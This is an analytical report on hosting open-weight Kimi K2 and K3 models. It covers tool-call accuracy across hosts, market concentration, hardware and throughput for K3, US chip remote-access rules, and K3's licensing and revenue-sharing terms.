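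When a developer ran the test on a copy of K2 served with vLLM, the copy made 218 valid tool calls in 4,000 requests, compared with 1,286 through Moonshot's API, according to vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*. The weights were fine, but vLLM left out the marker at the end of the prompt that shows it is the model's turn, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text. vLLM also converted empty messages into a form that Moonshot's template could not handle, which put stray characters in the prompt, and it discarded valid calls whose labels differed slightly from the official format.

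After Moonshot corrected the template, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000. More than 300 still failed, some because the model called tools that the request had not offered. Moonshot's API prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which restricts the model to the tools on offer, and vLLM had no equivalent. The API also relabels old tool calls before the model sees them, and hosts that downloaded the weights got neither feature.

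Moonshot released a broader suite, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, with K2.6. Moonshot's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* traces many of the complaints about K2 Thinking to wrong sampling settings, after which Moonshot's own API began to enforce the correct ones. But Moonshot also saw a stark gap between its API and another host's on a public benchmark, and when it tested more hosts, it found that such differences were widespread. The suite checks the settings first, then tests image reading, image preprocessing, long mathematical answers, tool calls and programming. The long answers can expose KV cache faults and damage from quantization that short tests miss. Moonshot kept the programming test private because it depends on other infrastructure. The full set took about 15 hours on two servers with eight Nvidia H20s each, a small expense for a host but a considerable one for a team running the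 model only for itself.

Moonshot also sells access to K2.6, so it gains if customers distrust its competitors. But it has improved those competitors' services by helping to fix vLLM and SGLang and giving hosts early access to models. Other evidence suggests that the problem is real and affects other models too. In *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, Willison (2025) reports that Artificial Analysis found surprising differences in mathematics exam scores between hosts of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model.

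### Listings, use and routing

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, measured how hosted open-weight models differ in practice. Several of the researchers work for QingCheng.AI, whose AI Ping service forwards customers' requests to hosts. They used a sample of AI Ping's request logs from October to December 2025, hosts' listings and prices, repeated speed measurements, and tests of how each API behaved. They argue that a customer buys a particular version of a model from a particular host, with its own price, speed, maximum prompt length and reliability, all of which can change from week to week.

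Of the 29 hosts in the sample, 24 offered at least one DeepSeek model. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 together received 32.0% of requests for the 16 model groups shown, and the top five groups received 87.4%. QwQ-32B, an older reasoning model from Alibaba, had a fair number of hosts but little traffic.

OpenRouter's data show the same gap between how many models a host lists and how much people use it. OpenRouter's *Providers* lists 73 models from DeepInfra and three from Xiaomi, yet Xiaomi handled about four times as many tokens in a month.

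Older versions also kept their users. Li and colleagues suggest that a company that has tested its product with one version has little reason to switch. K2 fits this pattern, at least on a small scale. Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026) estimates that on 11 October Moonshot served 1.6 billion tokens of K2.6 through OpenRouter, twice as many as it served of the newer K2.7 Code.

Most hosts' listed prices for popular models were within 5% of the developer's own, but their speeds varied widely. Some hosts cut the maximum prompt length, which makes their service useless for long documents. Li and colleagues also tested 18 hosts for support of two common API formats. On average, 12.2 hosts per model supported OpenAI's format and 3.6 supported Anthropic's. K2 Thinking had the most support for Anthropic's format, from half the hosts tested. Some hosts returned a success code when a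 request had failed, so a customer's software could not distinguish an error from an empty answer. Slow responses made up less than 0.3% of responses at some hosts with over a million calls and nearly 5% at some smaller ones, although the study does not define "slow".

Because hosts differ, routing (choosing a host for each request) can save money or time. Li and colleagues first rule out hosts that are down, lack the right API format or cannot take a long enough prompt. They then pick the remaining host with the lowest expected value of:

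**α × time to first token + β × cost − γ × output speed + δ × risk**

The weights α, β, γ and δ depend on the task. Someone chatting wants the first token quickly, while a program writing a long report needs high output speed. In the sample, 77.1% of default routing configurations favoured performance over cost.

They tested routing on two models:

| Model | Requests | Baseline | Result with routing |
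|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | about 1.5 million | 7,355 yuan at official prices | 4,577 yuan, a saving of 37.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | about 1 million | DeepSeek's own API | about 90% higher average output speed |

Neither comparison was a randomised trial. Li and colleagues also did not check that the answers were equally good, so some of the gain may have come from hosts that had quantized the model or run it badly. They acknowledge that QingCheng.AI has an interest in the results. The speed result is more relevant to very large models. Qwen3-32B is small enough to run on one accelerator, so its 37.8% saving is weak evidence about the price of a trillion-parameter model. About 89% of the requests appear to have come from within China, based on their recorded locations.

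### How concentrated the hosting is

These shares of requests describe models, not the companies that run them. For K2.6, OpenRouter publishes each host's share of tokens, which makes it possible to calculate a Herfindahl index, a standard measure of market concentration:

**H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²**

Each s is one host's market share in percent. The index is 10,000 when one host has the whole market and 1,000 when ten hosts have equal shares. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized hosts that would produce the same index.

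The table uses two copies of OpenRouter's page, one listing ten hosts and another from a different date listing 12. It combines DeepInfra's ordinary and priority services, which can be identified from the prices in DeepInfra's *moonshotai/Kimi-K2.6*.

| | Ten hosts listed | Twelve hosts listed |
|---|---|---|
| Largest host | 33.9% | 41.6% |
| Second | 19.3% | 14.9% |
| Third | 19.3% | 12.0% |
| Fourth | 10.0% | 8.6% |
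| Fifth | 6.3% | 7.4% |
| All others | 11.2% | 15.3% |
| Herfindahl index | 2,074 | 2,285 |
| Equivalent number of equal hosts | 4.8 | 4.4 |

The list with more hosts was more concentrated. Both concentration figures exceed 1,800, the level above which the 2023 US merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated. Yet customers could switch hosts by changing a setting, so the leader had little hold over them. The largest host was the fastest on both dates. The cheapest charged $1.80 per million output tokens, about half the leader's price, and carried less than 5% of the traffic. OpenRouter's default routing weighs price and speed for customers, so the traffic shares don't simply reflect what customers prefer.

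Judging by its prices, Moonshot itself served at most 8.6% of K2.6's traffic on OpenRouter. After it published the weights, other companies did nearly all the serving there, each under its own rules on misuse.

Customers who needed their requests kept within Europe had much less choice. OpenRouter offers that option, but it listed only one European host for K2.6, the Swedish company Inceptron, so the index for these customers was 10,000.

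OpenRouter's figures exclude users of Moonshot's own app, organisations that run K2.6 themselves, and customers who buy access directly from Moonshot, Fireworks or Microsoft. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenRouter's customers as mainly app developers, disproportionately young and startup-oriented. According to the paper, OpenRouter handled just over 100 trillion tokens in 2025, about as many as Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry processed in the second quarter of that year alone, although much of Azure's traffic went to closed models. Including a few large corporate contracts could therefore produce a very different ranking of K2.6's hosts.

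Hosts' shares also change quickly. In the week to 27 November 2026, Tencent's share of all OpenRouter traffic fell 34.1 percentage points and DeepSeek's rose 13.4 points, according to Vantage.

### Who owns the chips

K2.6 had more competing hosts than a typical closed model. Demirer and colleagues found that most closed models on OpenRouter had a single host, usually the developer. A few had up to five, but only under contracts that the developer can decline to renew. Hosts need no such contract for open models, and the number of hosts on OpenRouter grew from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025. Competition also shows in prices, which hosts changed in 5.5% of weeks for open models and 1.8% for closed models.

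That growth did not extend to every open model. Demirer and colleagues counted 14 models with at least ten hosts and 137 with only one. By August 2026, Vantage was tracking 103 hosts on OpenRouter, 82 of them with any observed use.

Many of these hosts may depend on the same few suppliers of hardware. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* puts Google's share at about a quarter, mostly in chips of its own design. Only part of the five companies' computing power is available to small hosts, because Meta has no cloud business and the other four use many of their chips for their own products or rent them to OpenAI and Anthropic. K2.6's hosting was more concentrated than chip ownership, with the five largest hosts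 carrying 85% to 89% of its tokens on OpenRouter.

Some K2.6 hosts own chips. Epoch AI classes CoreWeave and Nebius as neoclouds, newer cloud companies that focus on AI, and says there are at least dozens more. Large clouds sometimes rent from neoclouds, as Microsoft does, and rents that capacity to its own customers. Epoch AI counts chips under the cloud company that owns them rather than its tenants, and its figures don't show which K2.6 hosts rent chips or from whom. If CoreWeave used its own chips and the other nine hosts all rented from one company, calculating the index by chip owner would raise it from 2,074 to about 5,500 for the first snapshot.

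An owner's power over a host also depends on how easily the host can switch suppliers. A host that lost its supplier would need only eight H200s from another to run K2.6 again, but one with CoreWeave's traffic would need many more.

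## Kimi K3: the hardware it needs and who obtained it

A node of eight H200s can run any version of Kimi K2, but it can hold less than three quarters of Kimi K3. When Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July 2026, running them required either the newest accelerators from Nvidia or AMD, or several older nodes working as one machine.

### The memory sum

K3 has 2.78 trillion total parameters, of which 104.2 billion are active, according to Moonshot's technical report as cited in *Deconstructing the Kimi K3 Report* (2026). At 4 bits each, the parameters would take 1,390 GB. *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026), a guide from the accelerator rental company Hyperstack, gives a measured size of 1,560.94 GB for the published files. They are larger because they keep some parts at higher precision.

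Subtracting that from the advertised memory of various machines shows which of them can hold the weights:

| Hardware | Total memory | Left after loading the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 8 H200s | 1,128 GB | 433 GB short |
| 16 H100s | 1,280 GB | 281 GB short |
| 8 B200s | 1,536 GB | 25 GB short |
| 8 B300s or 8 MI355Xs | 2,304 GB | 743 GB |
| 32 H100s | 2,560 GB | 999 GB |
| 16 B200s | 3,072 GB | 1,511 GB |

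Eight Nvidia B200s fall short of the memory needed to hold K3 by less than 2% of the model's size, and even if it fit, they would have no memory left for conversations. *Kimi K3 Is Here*, the launch-day guide from the serving project vLLM, therefore recommends eight Nvidia B300s or eight AMD MI355Xs as the easiest way to run K3, with 16 B200s as an alternative. These requirements don't apply to heavily quantized copies on second-hand machines.

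A conversation with K3 takes up less memory than the model's size suggests. In 69 of its 93 layers, the attention mechanism keeps a summary of fixed size. Only the other 24 layers have a KV cache that grows with each token. That cache takes up about 28 kilobytes per token at 16 bits, based on the memory figures in Hyperstack's server log, compared with 70 for DeepSeek-V3. A conversation of a million tokens, the longest K3 accepts, would need about 14.5 GB at 8 bits, plus the fixed-size summaries.

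On that basis, the 743 GB left on a node of B300s could hold about 50 such conversations, but only if the cache is divided among the chips. The ordinary method, which splits each layer's weights across the chips, leaves a full copy of this kind of KV cache on every chip, so eight chips have room for about six full-length conversations. Hyperstack's own cluster shows the effect. Its advertised limit was the full million tokens, but its log shows a total cache of 140,352 tokens, too few for a conversation anywhere near that long.

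### From eight accelerators to 59 wafers

vLLM's developers measured K3 with a single user on GB300s, which pair the B300 generation of chips with Nvidia's own processors. Eight of them produced 111 tokens a second and 16 produced 118, so doubling the hardware did almost nothing for one person. A draft model did much more. This is a small model that guesses the next several tokens, which K3 then checks in one pass. It raised the speeds to 331 and 370 tokens a second.

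Hyperstack ran K3 on 32 H100s across four nodes, hardware that vLLM's guide doesn't list as sufficient. The model would have fit in the memory of 24 H100s, but the software split every layer equally among all the chips, so the number of chips had to divide both the model's 96 attention heads and its internal width of 7,168. The only such number that provided enough memory was 32. Other ways of splitting the model don't have this limit. Nvidia's *Kimi-K3*, a set of recipes for running the model, also uses four nodes, but it gives each node its own group of layers and splits each layer only within its node. In principle, this approach could fit K3 on three nodes of H100s.

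The 32 H100s cost $64 an hour at Hyperstack's rate for spare capacity, which the company can take back at any time. Setting up the model from scratch took about 52 minutes, most of it spent downloading, and cost about $55. The model ran very slowly, at 5.8 tokens a second for one request and 14.0 in total for four. K3 took 34 seconds to solve a short word problem with its reasoning set to low. The nodes communicated over ordinary Ethernet, and H100s have to convert K3's 4-bit weights to 16 bits during every calculation. At 14 tokens a second, a million output tokens would cost about $1,270. Hyperstack recommends the setup for evaluating the model and testing software with it, and for that it is cheap, since a team could try the unmodified K3 for an afternoon for a few hundred dollars.

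Nvidia's recipe for 32 H200s is fast enough for real work, but only for a few people at a time. Nvidia tested it on requests typical of software agents, with 64,000-token prompts, 90% cached, and 400-token replies. The cluster handled four requests at once at 40 tokens a second each, after a wait of 3.7 seconds. At the Akash rate used earlier, the cluster would cost $123 an hour, while the same work would bring in about $43 an hour at the API prices SemiAnalysis lists for Moonshot. With 16 GB200s, half as many chips, the same software handled seven requests at 56 tokens a second. Nvidia's best result on 16 GB300s was 36 requests at about the same speed, though that setup used a draft model and Nvidia assumed how often the model's predictions would be correct.

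Another figure, 59 chips, comes from a calculation in *How we deploy Trillion-parameter frontier models on Cerebras* (Chieng, 2026). Each Cerebras chip is the size of an entire silicon wafer and has 44 GB of very fast on-chip memory. Chieng rounds K3 up to 3 trillion parameters, which at 4 bits and 93 layers makes about 16 GB per layer. The 69 layers with fixed-size summaries fit two to a wafer, so they need 35 wafers. The other 24 layers get a wafer each, to leave room for their KV caches, which brings the total to 59. Cerebras advertises 1,000 to 2,000 tokens a second or more for models of several trillion parameters, but Chieng calls K3 an illustrative example and gives no measured speed for it.

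The table compares these cases with tests by Umans, a small host that ran K3 from the day of its release. The B300 rents are based on the price of $7.19 per accelerator per hour given in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The B200 rent is an estimate based on Umans' remark that B300s cost about 1.4 times as much.

| Hardware | Tested by | Rent per hour | Tokens per second, one user | Tokens per second, all users | What it shows |
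|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GB300s | vLLM | — | 111 | — | Loading |
| 8 B300s | Umans | $58 | — | 907 | Serving dozens of requests |
| 16 B200s | Umans | about $82 | 79.5 | 431 | Serving a small group |
| 16 B300s | Umans | $115 | 64.9 | 1,163 | Commercial serving |
| 32 H200s | Nvidia | $123 | 40, with four users | 113 | Serving four users |
| 32 H100s | Hyperstack | $64 | 5.8 | 14 | Loading |
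| 59 wafers | Not tested | — | — | — | A calculation |

The tests used prompts of very different lengths, so small differences between rows mean little. Large differences depend more on the generation of the chips and the links between them than on the number of chips.

### Why Moonshot recommends 64

According to Hyperstack, Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators because K3 runs more efficiently when more chips can exchange data at high speed. This is because K3 is sparse. Its router sends each token to 16 of 896 experts, so a batch needs 56 tokens to give each expert an average of one, compared with 32 for DeepSeek-V3. Matching the 256 tokens per expert that DeepSeek described would require processing more than 14,000 tokens at once. Holding that many conversations in memory takes many chips, which have to pass data to each other at every layer.

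Renting 64 B300s would cost $460 an hour, or about $4.0 million a year. *月之暗面宣称Kimi K3是“每人可用”的大模型，实则最低入场券200万* (张, 2026) puts the price of a server with eight MI355Xs at $250,000 to $350,000. Eight of these servers would cost $2.0 million to $2.8 million, before electricity, networking and staff. 张 quotes Moonshot's announcement that everyone can now download and deploy K3, but argues that a model this size is open to cloud companies and tech giants, while an individual just gets a 1.56 TB file.

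That is about right for individuals but too strong for companies. Moonshot recommends 64 accelerators for efficiency, but a much smaller system can still serve paying customers. For real production traffic, vLLM's later recipe, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, recommends only more than one node, and Umans sold access to K3 with two nodes.

### The hosts on release day

张 names five hosts that had K3 ready when the weights came out: Fireworks, Together AI, Nebius, Baseten and DigitalOcean. In its launch post, vLLM thanks Baseten and DigitalOcean as partners, along with Alibaba Cloud and Modal. All of these companies already rented out computing power or sold access to models. NVIDIA also offers a hosted trial.

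A listed K3 host may not offer the model's full capabilities. Featherless, another host, limits conversations to 32,000 tokens, about 3% of what the model accepts. A customer who wants K3 to work through a large body of code would need to use it elsewhere.

Umans' *Kimi K3 from day zero* describes how the company began hosting K3 without a partnership with Moonshot. According to Umans, developers now brief selected hosts before a release, and those hosts carry the first day's traffic in return for sharing revenue. Umans had no such arrangement and downloaded the public weights on 27 July. It had a test version running the same day and opened it to all customers on 1 August, charging $15 per million output tokens, the same as Moonshot. Umans did not need Moonshot's prior help to sell access, although K3's licence sets conditions for hosts above a revenue threshold.

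Umans benefited from other people's early access. Moonshot had shared K3's design with vLLM's developers before the release, and LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) describes similar work with Moonshot and Nvidia. K3 needed this preparation more than K2 did, because its fixed-size summaries broke many of the assumptions in serving software. Without it, Umans would have had no software that could run the weights efficiently. Umans acknowledges this and credits the two projects with making a same-day launch possible.

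Umans is also not small by most standards. It funds itself, but says it processes a trillion tokens a week, roughly half of what OpenRouter averaged in 2025. It already had engineers who ran other large models, and it could get two nodes of B200s and later two of B300s at short notice. Its example shows that an established independent host can run K3, but not that a newcomer can.

### What Umans tried

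Umans first ran K3 on 16 B200s with vLLM. It put a copy of the attention layers on each of the two nodes and split the experts between the nodes. Within a day the system could call tools correctly. It could also process a 1,047,888-token prompt in two and a half minutes. It could then start answering a follow-up question in two seconds because the earlier text was cached.

But the system could safely run only two agent sessions at a time. (An agent session is a long conversation in which a program repeatedly calls the model to carry out a task.) When Umans tried four and eight sessions, the KV cache filled to 95–98% and the work stopped. With two sessions, each ran at a good speed of 50 to 64 tokens a second, but cost about $41 an hour at the estimated rent.

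Umans used SGLang to run the same 16 chips as a single unit, dividing each conversation's cache among them instead of keeping repeated copies. This raised the cache capacity from 3.3 million tokens to 22.7 million, enough for about 150 sessions of 150,000 tokens each. Speed then became the limit, because the two nodes never produced more than about 430 tokens a second in total. If all 150 sessions had been generating text at once, each would have received fewer than three tokens a second.

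Umans tested this arrangement and the B300s with prompts of 8,192 tokens and replies of 1,000, clearing the cache before each round. With 16 requests at once, one node of B300s produced 552 tokens a second and the two nodes of B200s produced 368. Each B300 therefore produced three times as much as each B200, for about 1.4 times the rent. Serving K3 on the older B200s cost more, even for a host that could get plenty of them.

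Umans's production system had two nodes of B300s, one for reading prompts and one for writing replies. With 64 requests at once, it produced 1,163 tokens a second, and each reply arrived at 32 tokens a second or more once it had started. Renting the two nodes costs about $1.0 million a year. At full load, that comes to about $27 per million output tokens, including the cost of reading eight input tokens for each one written. Umans reports that its first 33 production requests succeeded, which is a small sample, and recommends four such nodes for anyone building a proper service.

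A fifth arrangement limited prompts to 65,000 tokens, and Umans dropped it.

Umans also tested a draft model and got very different results from vLLM. With eight agent sessions running on the B200s under SGLang, the draft model cut total output by 27% and the space for conversations by 80%. The software had K3 check eight positions at a time and kept only 1.2 tokens on average. Checking bad guesses barely slows a single user because the chips have spare computing capacity, but on a busy server other customers need that capacity. vLLM's 370 tokens a second is therefore a poor guide to what a host's customers will receive, although it is a fair figure for one person using 16 GB300s alone. Umans expects draft models to become worthwhile when the software can skip checking the least promising guesses.

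Umans sells access to K3, so it has some interest in looking competent, but it published its software versions and raw records, and other results are consistent with its own. It quotes figures from the company Wafer, which used shorter prompts and a draft model and reported 498 tokens a second on 16 B200s, 952 on eight MI355Xs and 1,568 on eight B300s.

### Moonshot's own shortage

Moonshot ran short of computing power before anyone else could run K3. On 19 July 2026, a few days after launching the model, it stopped accepting new subscriptions. *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) quotes the company as saying that demand over the previous 48 hours had nearly reached its capacity. Existing subscribers kept their access, and Moonshot promised to admit new ones in batches as it added hardware. Many users also found K3 noticeably slower than the leading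 American models.

Moonshot released the weights eight days later, and anyone it had turned away could then go to another host. These hosts added capacity that Moonshot didn't have to find or pay for, although Moonshot gave up some of the revenue. It had planned the release before the shortage, so relieving the shortage was probably not the motive.

Moonshot depends heavily on other companies' chips. *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the company rents the computing power it uses for training and prefers providers outside China. Renting lets a company expand quickly when a model becomes popular, but only if providers are able and allowed to rent to it.

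### Huawei's Ascend chips

Chinese hosts have an alternative to American chips. 张 reports that Huawei announced support for K3 on its Ascend accelerators on the day of the release. vLLM's recipe links to a version of the weights for Ascend and a tutorial for running it. The weights stay at 4 bits, and the calculations use 8-bit inputs.

This saves a Chinese host from adapting K3 itself, which would be a large job because the design is so unusual. It is less clear how many chips the host would need, because the recipe gives a minimum of eight for Nvidia's and AMD's accelerators but no number for Ascend. Neither the recipe nor Huawei's announcement includes speeds like those Umans measured. The best evidence that Ascend could support a service of this kind is DeepSeek's use of it for V4.1 Flash, a model about a fifth of K3's size. A host would also have to compete with DeepSeek and others to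 get enough of the chips.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has restricted the other route, renting American chips in data centres abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. Data centres already providing such power have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence to continue.

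The rule depends on who the customer is, regardless of whose model the chips run. An American or European host can keep serving K3 to its own customers, while Moonshot may be unable to rent the same chips to do so. It is less clear whether a host could handle Moonshot's overflow traffic, since the rule covers computing power supplied "to or for" Chinese companies.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. A single K3 system of 64 accelerators would be well below it, even with B300s. A service the size of DeepSeek's in February 2025, which used an average of 1,814 H800s, would be more than twice the threshold. A Chinese company could therefore rent enough chips abroad for a modest K3 service, but would need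 a licensed data centre to serve a large market from there. Splitting the chips among several sites won't necessarily avoid this requirement, because the rule combines data centres that share work over a network.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security says in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that its restrictions will make it harder for Chinese companies to train advanced models on American chips. But its summary exempts only commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media, so running a chatbot for customers appears to be treated like any other use. Training models and serving customers also compete for the same chips. The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing power, and a company that short of chips would have fewer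 to spare for customers.

A second part of the rule affects non-Chinese hosts. Advanced chips now need a licence to go to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. A supplier needs a licence to sell a Singaporean company a node of B300s for serving K3 in Singapore, but not to sell the same node to an American competitor there.

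Chips that Chinese companies can no longer rent may become easier for other hosts to get. By late November, data centres in Asia were approaching American customers to replace Chinese demand, according to The Business Times, and the rental price of a B300 had fallen 7% since the end of October. The price could have fallen for other reasons, but a host outside China now pays about $35 an hour less to run K3 on a system of 64.

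## Kimi K3's licence: who may sell access to the model

A company with the hardware to run Kimi K3 may still need Moonshot AI's permission to sell access to it. Moonshot published the Kimi K3 License with the model's weights. The licence keeps the K2 licence's condition about displaying the model's name and adds a stricter condition for companies that host models.

### What the licence allows

The opening grant is almost as broad as the MIT licence. Anyone may download K3 for free, run it, modify it, fine-tune it and sell copies, as long as they keep the copyright notice and obey the law. There is no list of forbidden uses.

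Section 2 covers "Model as a Service", which means giving other people access to a language model, for example through an API, with meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data. A company with such a business needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use of K3 if its revenue from all sources, including that of its affiliates, exceeds $20 million in any 12 consecutive months. A company above this threshold that hosts only other models would still need the agreement to use K3 in a shopping app.

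The definition excludes products in which the model only powers specific features. A bank with $10 billion in revenue can therefore use K3 in a customer service chatbot without asking Moonshot, unless another part of its group sells model access. The definition also excludes services that pass requests to a model hosted by someone else, so a marketplace such as OpenRouter is not a host when it forwards requests.

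Under section 3, a product that uses K3 must prominently display the name "Kimi K3" if it has more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. The K2 licence, reproduced in the ScanCode LicenseDB catalogue of software licences, has the same thresholds. The K3 licence's hosting condition also has a $20 million threshold, but it applies to a whole group's annual revenue rather than one product's monthly revenue.

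Internal use is exempt from both conditions, whatever the company's size, but only if the company keeps the model, its outputs and its capabilities from third parties. Amazon's staff could ask K3 questions without an agreement, but the exemption might not apply if Amazon sold code that K3 wrote. Use through Moonshot's own products or its "certified inference partners" is also exempt.

### A start-up and a cloud company

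A start-up that earned $19 million in the past 12 months, all from hosting models, and has no affiliates can sell access to K3 without asking or paying Moonshot. But if a new customer adds $500,000 a month to otherwise steady sales, the start-up's 12-month revenue will pass $20 million in the third month. The licence has no grace period, so by then the start-up must either have an agreement with Moonshot or stop using K3 commercially. It would be negotiating with Moonshot while its customers already depended on the model. If the start-up had an affiliate that earned another $2 million from selling office furniture, it would have needed the agreement from the start. The licence doesn't define "affiliate", so the start-up may also have to ask a lawyer whether its main investor's other companies count.

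The threshold is low compared with the cost of the hardware. Renting the 64 B300s that Moonshot recommends costs about $4.0 million a year, so a host whose revenue only just covered its rent would reach the $20 million threshold with about five such systems.

A cloud company with $100 billion in annual revenue would need an agreement before adding K3 to its catalogue, even though it had not yet sold any K3 tokens, because the group takes in $20 million in less than two hours.

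Without one, the cloud company could still earn money from K3 by renting machines to customers who install the model themselves. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Deploying Kimi K3 on AWS* (2026), a copy of Amazon's own guide, describes two ways to do this. The customer is then the one using the software, and Moonshot appears to have no claim on the rent. The cloud company could also sell access to a copy that another host runs. According to TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026), Microsoft's customers could get K3 this way by 30 July, three days after Moonshot published the weights.

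### The talks over a 30% share

The licence sets no price for the separate agreement. Reuters reported on 26 August 2026 that Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of their revenue from K3-related services, citing three unnamed people familiar with the talks (*Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Google, Amazon over Kimi K3 revenue*, published in The Jerusalem Post). The sources said the talks were at an early stage and that Moonshot had already signed similar agreements with some smaller cloud providers. Chinasoft, a Chinese IT services company, had announced a revenue-sharing deal in July without disclosing the split.

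According to one of the three, the companies still had to settle how to divide the revenue, who could see which data, and how to audit the number of tokens sold. All of this is harder with large cloud companies. *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了*, an article from Tencent's technology news service (腾讯科技), notes that these companies sell through annual contracts with discounts, reserved capacity and bundles of several AI products. If K3 is one item in a contract worth tens of millions of dollars, someone has to decide how much of that money to attribute to it. Moonshot also needs usage records to calculate its share, while the cloud company has to protect its customers' data.

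China Newsweek's *杨植麟，要跟美国巨头“算账”* (2026) raises a more basic question: whether the 30% would come out of everything the customer pays or only what is left after computing costs. Umans' production system of two B300 nodes roughly illustrates the difference. At Moonshot's prices of about $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, a million output tokens and the accompanying eight million input tokens bring in $39. Serving them costs about $27 in hardware at full load. The table compares this with a host with half the computing costs.

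| Per million output tokens, with eight million input tokens | Two nodes of B300s | Host with half the computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $39.00 | $39.00 |
| Computing cost | $27.00 | $13.50 |
| Left if Moonshot takes 30% of revenue | $0.30 | $13.80 |
| Left if Moonshot takes 30% after computing costs | $8.40 | $17.85 |

A 30% share of revenue would take almost all of the smaller system's margin before staff and idle hours, but less than half of the cheaper system's. The calculation ignores discounts for cached input, and smaller hosts may have negotiated more lenient terms, but the same percentage is still much easier for an efficient host to bear.

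The investor Guo Tao told China Newsweek that 30% was probably the most Moonshot could get, and that it would be very hard to get from the large clouds, which have plenty of other models to sell. Unlike Moonshot, they also have business customers who have already finished their purchasing and security checks. But a cloud company can accept a thin margin on K3 if the model keeps customers who also pay it for storage and databases. 腾讯科技 adds that Moonshot's position will weaken as soon as a cheaper model with a looser licence matches K3.

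At least one of the three talks seems to have succeeded. On 21 September, TMTPost's *亚马逊官宣接入Kimi K3，Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* reported that Amazon had added K3 to Bedrock, its service for selling access to models, and that revenue sharing had taken effect. Alibaba Cloud had reached a similar arrangement. TMTPost doesn't give the percentage of revenue shared. It presents the deal as the start of revenue sharing with the world's three largest clouds, but it names only one American company, Amazon.

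The deal is a change for Amazon, which had offered an earlier Kimi model, K2.5, since February (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models*, 2026). Before K3, the public licences of Chinese open models generally didn't require cloud providers to share their revenue.

### Why hosts charge about the same

In late August, Together AI and Modal charged about the same as Moonshot for access to K3, and DigitalOcean charged slightly less, according to 腾讯科技. The outlet argues that companies with different hardware and costs would not naturally charge the same price for an open model. It interprets the similar prices as a sign that Moonshot is running something like a sales network, though it found no evidence that Moonshot sets its partners' prices.

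But similar prices are normal in this market. Li and colleagues found the same pattern for popular models, chiefly DeepSeek's, whose hosts owe the developer nothing. Umans matched Moonshot's price without a partnership, and its costs left it little room to go lower. A developer's list price is also a convenient starting point for a host that doesn't yet know its own costs.

K2.6 is the best evidence on the other side, because in October every other host with a listed price in Artificial Analysis' comparison charged 13% to 17% less than Moonshot. But those hosts had had six months to compete, and K2.6 runs on a single node of H200s. K3's prices would be more suspicious if they stayed this close together while the hardware became cheaper.

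Revenue sharing could also keep prices up without any agreement on prices. A host that hands over 30% of its revenue has to charge at least 43% more than its other costs to break even, while Moonshot pays no such share on its own API.

### Other licences of 2026

Alibaba chose a similar approach for Qwen 3.8 Max, whose weights it published in August. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* and *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* both report that businesses with revenue above $50 million over 12 months need a separate licence. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, says that 95 billion of the model's parameters are active and that the downloadable version handles only text. The hosted version also accepts images.

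| Model | Who needs further permission | Revenue threshold | What they need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Hosts | $20 million in 12 months | Agreement with Moonshot |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | Hosts and makers of AI work assistants | $50 million in 12 months | Separate licence |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Hosts and makers of AI work assistants | None | Separate licence |
| GLM-5.3 | Hosts | $10 billion in 12 months | Security review by Z.ai |
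| DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 Flash | Nobody | — | — |

Qwen 3.8 Max has a higher threshold than K3, but the threshold applies to more kinds of business. The licence for a smaller model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, defines an AI work assistant as a stand-alone product mainly for coding or office work. A company that earns $60 million a year from a coding assistant and does no hosting could build it on K3 without asking Moonshot, but would need Alibaba's permission to build it on Qwen 3.8 Max. With Flash-Next, it would need permission before its first sale, even though that model is smaller, because Qwen set no minimum revenue for it.

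MiniMax, another Chinese developer, also requires large commercial users to get written permission, according to 腾讯科技, which doesn't give the revenue level.

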